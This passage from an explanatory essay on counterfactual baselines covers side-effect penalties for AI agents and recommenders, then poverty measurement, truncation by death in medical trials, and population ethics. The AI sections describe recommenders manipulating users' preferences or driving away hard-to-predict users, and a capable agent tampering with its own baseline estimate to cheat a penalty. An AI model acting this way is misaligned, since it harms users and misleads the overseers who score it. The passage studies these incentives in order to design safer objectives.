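The penalised recommender got about 30% less engagement but served people much better by the standards they would have had without it. However, the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real users may respond differently. The objective also penalises changes that people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy jazz.

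### Path-specific objectives

Another approach is to stop rewarding a system for one kind of influence while leaving the rest of its objective alone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by manipulating it. Their objective values each action as if the delicate part were in the state it would have reached under a default action:

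score of action a = reward from a, with the delicate part as it would be under the default

In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent pushes that person into a river. Under the path-specific objective, the designer treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

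Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used to study context swapping. They treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. Loyalty determined how often each type of user appeared. The objective slowed the change in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but couldn't stop it, because even random recommendations altered tastes in this simulation. As intended, the objective had no appreciable effect on how fast the user base changed, so any incentive to select users remained.

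A designer could instead treat the user base as delicate, although Farquhar and colleagues did not test this. In the earlier example, a system predicts 90% of the clicks of 800 users and 40% of the clicks of 200 others. If 50 of the 200 would leave under the default, the company would score the system as if 800 regular and 150 hard-to-predict users remained, which gives 82%. If the system drove away another 100 of the hard-to-predict users, its score would stay at 82%, whereas the plain average over the remaining users would rise to 87%. But the score also would not improve if the system persuaded any of the 50 to stay.

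### People whose preferences change

If a system can change what people want, designers must decide which preferences to judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as any difference from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had always done nothing. In one of its examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first values the first conspiracy post at −100, but once converted he values each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

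Judging by natural preferences would protect Bob, since he wouldn't have become a conspiracy theorist on his own. It works less well for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition without acting on it. A system that serves this natural preference will push him into becoming a poet, which he will hate.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious ones requires that:

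value of the system's behaviour, judged by θ ≥ value of doing nothing, judged by θ

Here θ is a set of preferences the person could come to hold, and the condition must be true for every θ. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the condition, because his two possible selves disagree about everything else.

The same test may be more useful for groups of users than for one person's possible selves. It would require that no group, counting people who leave, fare worse than it would have without the system. A company could not then make up for failing 200 difficult users by pleasing the other 800. This too is an inference, and the test would be very restrictive if any improvement for one group slightly harmed another.

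### Work from 2025 and 2026

The older baselines are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalize one action repeatedly or penalize inaction. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures suit only fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require the designer to observe the state of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents during evaluation.

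*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extended the idea to such agents by having several overseers score each proposed action against a default, such as deferring or doing nothing. This avoids the need to describe the whole world, but the guarantee of few bad outcomes still depends on the default being safe.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline to define harm instead of penalising change. The baseline is the value, by the designer's own preferences, of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. An agent is harmful if it does worse than that. To judge how harmful it is, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. If the baseline is worth 100 and the unrelated course of events is worth 0, an agent that achieves 95 has done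 some damage, while one that achieves 5 has destroyed almost all the value that would have existed without it.

Unlike a side-effect penalty, this definition doesn't count an improvement as a fault, and a system that kept 40 users by serving them well would score well. But it requires a correct account of what people value, which side-effect penalties were meant to make unnecessary. It is therefore better suited to analysing risk than to training a system directly.

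### Who estimates the baseline

All these methods depend on an estimate of something that didn't happen. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what would follow if it did nothing. In 2020 the agent instead used its own experience of doing nothing, and assumed that the world would stay the same in any situation where it had never tried that. The two approaches gave similar results in the grid worlds used for testing. But in a changing environment, an agent that rarely does nothing would mistake the effects of other people's actions for its own, and could start to interfere with those actions.

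Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study gives some idea of how large the errors can be. They trained a model of users' tastes on records of past recommendations and used it both to train new recommenders and to score them. For the recommender without a penalty, which manipulated people, the model estimated a total score of 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. For the penalised one, it estimated 15.15, close to the true figure of 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly, but a company that relied on its scores to decide whether a system was safe enough to release could have been badly misled.

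A capable system might also deliberately influence the baseline estimate. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed methods in which the agent predicts its own baseline, and noted that one of them assumes the agent won't tamper with its model of the world to cheat. A system penalised for driving people away would benefit from an estimate that they would have left anyway, and one rewarded for improving on the baseline would benefit from making the baseline look worse.

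Farquhar and colleagues require that the estimate not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. A company could try to meet this condition by having a separate team run a randomised holdout, with some users on a default feed, but the system might still affect those users. Suppose 90% of people on the default feed stay for a year, compared with 92% of those who get recommendations, a gain of two percentage points. If the recommender drew people's friends into arguments that made the default feed unpleasant too, and only 86% stayed there, the measured gain would rise to six points without anyone being better served. Friends, publishers and rival services also adapt more to a popular system the longer it runs, so its default feed becomes a worse guide to what would happen without the system.

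## What the remedies can say when the scored party affects who exists

The remedies so far assume that everyone has a result to record. But someone who dies before the measurement date has no income or quality of life to measure, and someone who is never born has no results at all. Whoever designs the score must decide how to value death or never existing, and better data cannot settle that.

### Poverty falls when poor people die

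The usual poverty rate is the number of poor people divided by the number of people alive, so it falls whenever a poor person dies. Kanbur and Mukherjee drew attention to this result, now known as the mortality paradox, in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (2003). Any average over the living has the same flaw. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that judging a society by its average welfare "cannot escape recommending the death of all those below the social mean".

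Kanbur and Mukherjee's remedy is to keep counting people who died early. They choose a normal lifespan, such as 80 years, and include everyone who would be alive today if they had lived that long. Each person who died early gets an assumed income that is no higher than their income when alive, and that stays above the poverty line if they were never poor.

Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, argue that continuing to count dead people at their old incomes may not go far enough. If an epidemic kills poor people, measured poverty then stays the same even though those people have lost years of life they wanted. They instead assign everyone who died early, rich or poor, the income at which a person would be indifferent between living and dying. This income is normally far below the poverty line, so everyone who died early counts as poor.

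Suppose a town has 100 people, of whom 20 are poor, and then ten of the poor and five of the others die early:

| | Counted as poor | Counted in total | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deaths | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Living people only | 10 | 85 | 12% |
| Kanbur and Mukherjee | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Lefebvre and colleagues | 25 | 100 | 25% |

Both corrections remove the reward for letting poor people die, and the second adds a penalty when people who were not poor die early. A poor person's death leaves both corrected rates unchanged, because that person already counted as poor. But under the second method, the death would raise a measure of how far people fall below the poverty line.

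Lefebvre and colleagues applied both methods to Belgians aged 60 and over, adding the people who would have been alive if everyone had lived as long as the highest earners in Flanders. The ordinary poverty rate was 20.8%. Counting the missing people at their former incomes raised it to 21.7%, and counting them at the indifference income raised it to 29.0%. In Wallonia, the French-speaking south, women had a higher ordinary rate than men (21.6% against 18.9%), but the second method gave men, who die younger, the higher rate (31.9% against 29.4%).

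The researchers put the indifference income at €284 a year, a figure that depends heavily on their assumptions about how people value income. Any figure below the poverty line of €10,236 would give the same 29.0%, but measures of how far people fall below the line do depend on the indifference income chosen. The 29.0% is not a poverty rate in the usual sense, since it includes wealthy people who died early.

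The choice of method can affect policy. A government judged by the ordinary poverty rate would score better by giving money to the elderly poor than by offering poor people free health care, because health care keeps more of them alive to be counted. With the indifference income, keeping poor people alive would no longer raise the rate and would lower a measure of how far people fall below the poverty line.

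According to a seminar summary from the Tinbergen Institute, a later measure needs only the weaker assumption that someone who dies early is no better off than a poor person, whereas ordinary measures implicitly treat death as preferable to poverty. *Too Young to Die* found that leaving out early deaths understated total global deprivation in 2015 by at least 36%.

### Comparing survivors in a trial

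Medical trials have the same problem when they measure something other than survival. Suppose investigators want to know how a drug affects quality of life after two years, but some patients die first. Statisticians call this truncation by death. It differs from ordinary missing data because the patients who died have no quality of life at two years to measure.

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, shows how misleading a comparison of survivors can be. In this invented example, there are four types of patient:

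| Type of patient | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survives only if treated | 40% | 600 | Dies |
| Survives only if untreated | 20% | Dies | 800 |
| Dies either way | 20% | Dies | Dies |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also improves quality of life by 200 points for patients who would survive with or without it, the only ones who have a score in both cases. Yet treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors 750, so the drug appears to do harm. The averages cover different people, because the treated survivors include many frail patients whom the drug kept alive.

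Rubin's solution is to estimate the effect only among patients who would survive either way, known as the survivor average causal effect:

effect = average of (Y¹ − Y⁰) among people who would survive with or without treatment

This group works somewhat like a fixed cohort. Treatment determines who survives, but it can't change who would have survived in both cases.

Investigators can't identify these people, because a treated patient who survives might have died without the drug, and nobody sees both outcomes. In Rubin's example, the trial data alone are consistent with an effect anywhere between −200 and 200. Wrongly assuming that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived would narrow the range to between −150 and 0, which excludes the true answer. Detailed measurements taken before treatment can help if they predict who will survive.

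Investigators could instead give death a score. If death counts as 0, the treated group averages 420 and the untreated group 300. More generally, if death counts as v:

advantage of treatment = 120 − 0.2v

The drug looks better if v is below 600 and worse if v is above 600. Rubin regards any choice of v as a value judgement that may differ between patients, because a weak 90-year-old might accept a quality of life that an Olympic athlete would not.

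The choice of method matters less when treatment has little effect on survival. In *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a trial of two radiotherapy schedules for 686 people with advanced cancer. About 40% of each group had died by the eighth week. They handled the deaths in four ways, including scoring them as zero and comparing only survivors. The estimated difference in quality of life was about 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale with every method, and each result could have been due to chance. Comparing survivors was reasonable here because neither schedule aimed to prolong life and survival was similar in both groups.

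The survivor average causal effect is too narrow to be the only measure in a hospital's score. In Rubin's example, the hospital would get no credit for the 40% of patients whom the drug saves and no penalty for the 20% whom it kills. A regulator would also have to count survival and decide how much a life saved is worth compared with an improvement in quality of life.

### Adding people to a population

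Births raise the opposite problem. *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives the example of Linda, who would have had a happy life if Lucia and Leo had had a child together. But they never meet, so Linda never exists. Philosophers call her a merely possible person.

Suppose a government is responsible for 100 people, each with a lifetime well-being of 8, on a scale where 0 marks a life barely worth living. Its policies could lead to more births without affecting anyone already alive:

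| | Average on the fixed list | Average over everyone | Total over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 8 | 8 | 800 |
| 20 people added at 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 900 |
| 20 people added at −5 | 8 | 5.8 | 700 |
| 2 people added at −5 | 8 | 7.7 | 790 |

With a fixed list, adding people, whether happy or miserable, does not in itself change the government's score. The score would fall if happy newcomers took even a little from the original 100.

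The other two scores also have faults. The average over everyone is higher after adding two miserable people than after adding 20 happy ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. The total avoids that, but it can be raised just by adding more people. 10,000 people at 0.1 have a total of 1,000, which is higher than the total for the original 100 people, even though the lives in the larger population are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

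### Counting only those who exist anyway

The fixed list resembles necessitarianism, the ethical view that only people who will exist whatever we decide should count in the decision. Greaves notes in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about the value of different populations, that David Heyd advocates this view. Peter Singer discusses it sympathetically under the name "prior existence view", without strongly endorsing it.

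A list of names drawn up today omits future children who will be born whatever the government does, so it is stricter than necessitarianism and closer to presentism, the view that only people alive now count. Presentism implies that it doesn't matter whether future generations live in bliss or in torment, and Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of it. A rolling list that added each new generation would avoid that implication, but the government could then affect its score by influencing who is born.

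The best defence of necessitarianism starts from the idea that morality is about doing good to people, not about producing as much well-being as possible. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If nobody creates Linda, no one has lost out.

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against necessitarianism and related theories but explains why they are attractive. They don't require us to create a happy person instead of helping someone who already exists. They also don't require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living so that a vast number of others can have one too. The equivalent rule for a scored party is that it cannot make up for failing its present patients by creating happy new ones.

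Miserable lives are a serious problem for this defence. In one of Thornley's examples, Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If those people don't count, Nikita has acted wrongly, which is hard to believe. Many philosophers therefore prefer an asymmetric view, which counts the bad lives we might create but not the good ones.

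An asymmetric score would restore the penalty for adding miserable people, but it could be very harsh. Suppose a fertility clinic lost points for every child with a bad life and gained none for the others. The children could only lower its score, and it could avoid the penalty by closing. Some versions of the view soften this by letting enough good lives offset the bad ones, although the good lives still give no positive reason to create anyone.

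Necessitarianism also makes the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. Greaves describes a case of this kind, here with illustrative numbers:

| | Existing patient's well-being | Child's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 100 |
| Option B | 11 | 1 |
| Option C | 10 | Never exists |

If only A and B are available, the child will exist either way and so counts, which makes A much better. If C is also available, the child's existence depends on the choice, so only the patient counts and B becomes the best option. It seems wrong that adding the option of not having the child should make it acceptable to give that child a far worse life.

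A defender can reply that the patient makes two decisions. She first decides whether to have a child, and once the child is going to exist, the child's well-being counts and A is better than B. This is a good answer when the decisions come one after the other, but sometimes a single act determines both whether a child exists and how well her life goes.

Counting only the people who turn out to exist doesn't solve the problem either. Under that rule, called actualism, the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which one happens. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024) describes a case in which one version of actualism recommends choices that are worse for everyone whose interests it counts.

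### The non-identity problem

Parfit showed that many choices that seem to harm a future child instead determine which child is born. Suppose a woman has an illness that would leave a child conceived now with a well-being of 1. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child with a well-being of 100. The later child would come from a different egg and sperm and so would be a different person. If she doesn't wait, she doesn't make her child worse off, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Most people still think she should wait.

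This is the non-identity problem. Each child exists in only one outcome, so neither the simplest form of necessitarianism nor a fixed list of names gives a reason to prefer the healthy one.

The views Thornley calls "wide" avoid this by treating the two possible children as counterparts, almost as if they were the same person. A health authority could similarly list places instead of names, for example "the next child of each patient", and record how well the child in each place fared. The clinic would then score 100 for advising the woman to wait and 1 for advising her not to.

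But this gives up part of the original defence, which rested only on doing good to people. The healthy child's birth is a better outcome, although it isn't better for anyone in particular. Listing places also doesn't show whether it is good to fill a place that would otherwise have stayed empty.

### The value of never existing

If a child exists only because of a fertility clinic, a counterfactual baseline has no other life to compare with hers. If her lifetime well-being is 80 and never existing counts as 0, the clinic has done 80 points of good. If never existing has no value for her, not even zero, the clinic's effect on her can't be calculated.

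A statistician might restrict the comparison to people who would exist whatever the clinic does, as Rubin restricts comparisons to people who would survive under either treatment. These are the same people whose interests count under necessitarianism. But this restriction excludes every child whose existence depends on the clinic.

Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Thornley cites John Broome's argument that it cannot. If existing were better for Linda than not existing, not existing would be worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

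Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert argue that Broome's argument fails, and Melinda Roberts also holds that existence can be better for a person. One objection is to the argument's first step. If Linda exists, it may be true that her life is better for her than never having lived, even though nobody could have made that comparison if she hadn't been born.

Broome's side explains more simply why nobody is wronged by not being created. However, similar reasoning implies that existing can't be worse for someone than never existing. Anyone who also believes that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody must then accept that creating a person in constant agony is no worse than creating nobody. That is a strong reason to reject at least one of the two claims.

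A funder can avoid the comparison by asking how good the world is overall, instead of how good existence is for the child. If it adds up everyone's well-being, a child who never exists contributes nothing to the total. This doesn't require the claim that she has a well-being of zero. The funder could also subtract a fixed amount, called a critical level, for each person added:

value of adding a person = the person's well-being − critical level

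A child with a well-being of 80 adds 30 points if the critical level is 50 but subtracts 10 if it is 90, and no trial or holdout can show which level is right. A high level can make it better to add a few miserable people than many people with reasonably good lives, while a low one brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

A funder can avoid much of this by scoring a fertility clinic on what it does for its patients, who already exist. Births per IVF cycle started is such a score. But a clinic could raise that score in ways that are bad for the children, so the funder would still need a separate standard for their welfare.

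### Newcomers and risk adjustment

Risk adjustment, which already accounts for people who arrive during the year, can also keep births from distorting an average. In the government example, suppose similar governments achieve a well-being of 8 for people like the original 100 and 5 for people like the 20 newcomers. Adding the newcomers lowers both the plain average and the expected average to 7.5, so the government's adjusted score doesn't change.

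The adjusted score also stays the same if the newcomers have a well-being of −5 and similar governments would have achieved −5 for them. If the government achieves −4 instead, its score rises with each miserable person it adds. Adjustment can usefully show that the government does better than its peers with such people, but not whether it should have brought them into existence.

Experience with fixed populations cannot fill this gap. Greaves points out that the total and the average rank outcomes the same way when the number of people stays the same. A regulator could therefore use either for years without discovering which it ought to prefer. Philosophers have also proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of conditions that each seem compelling, such as avoiding both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion while not favouring inequality. Some respond by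 accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and others by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available.
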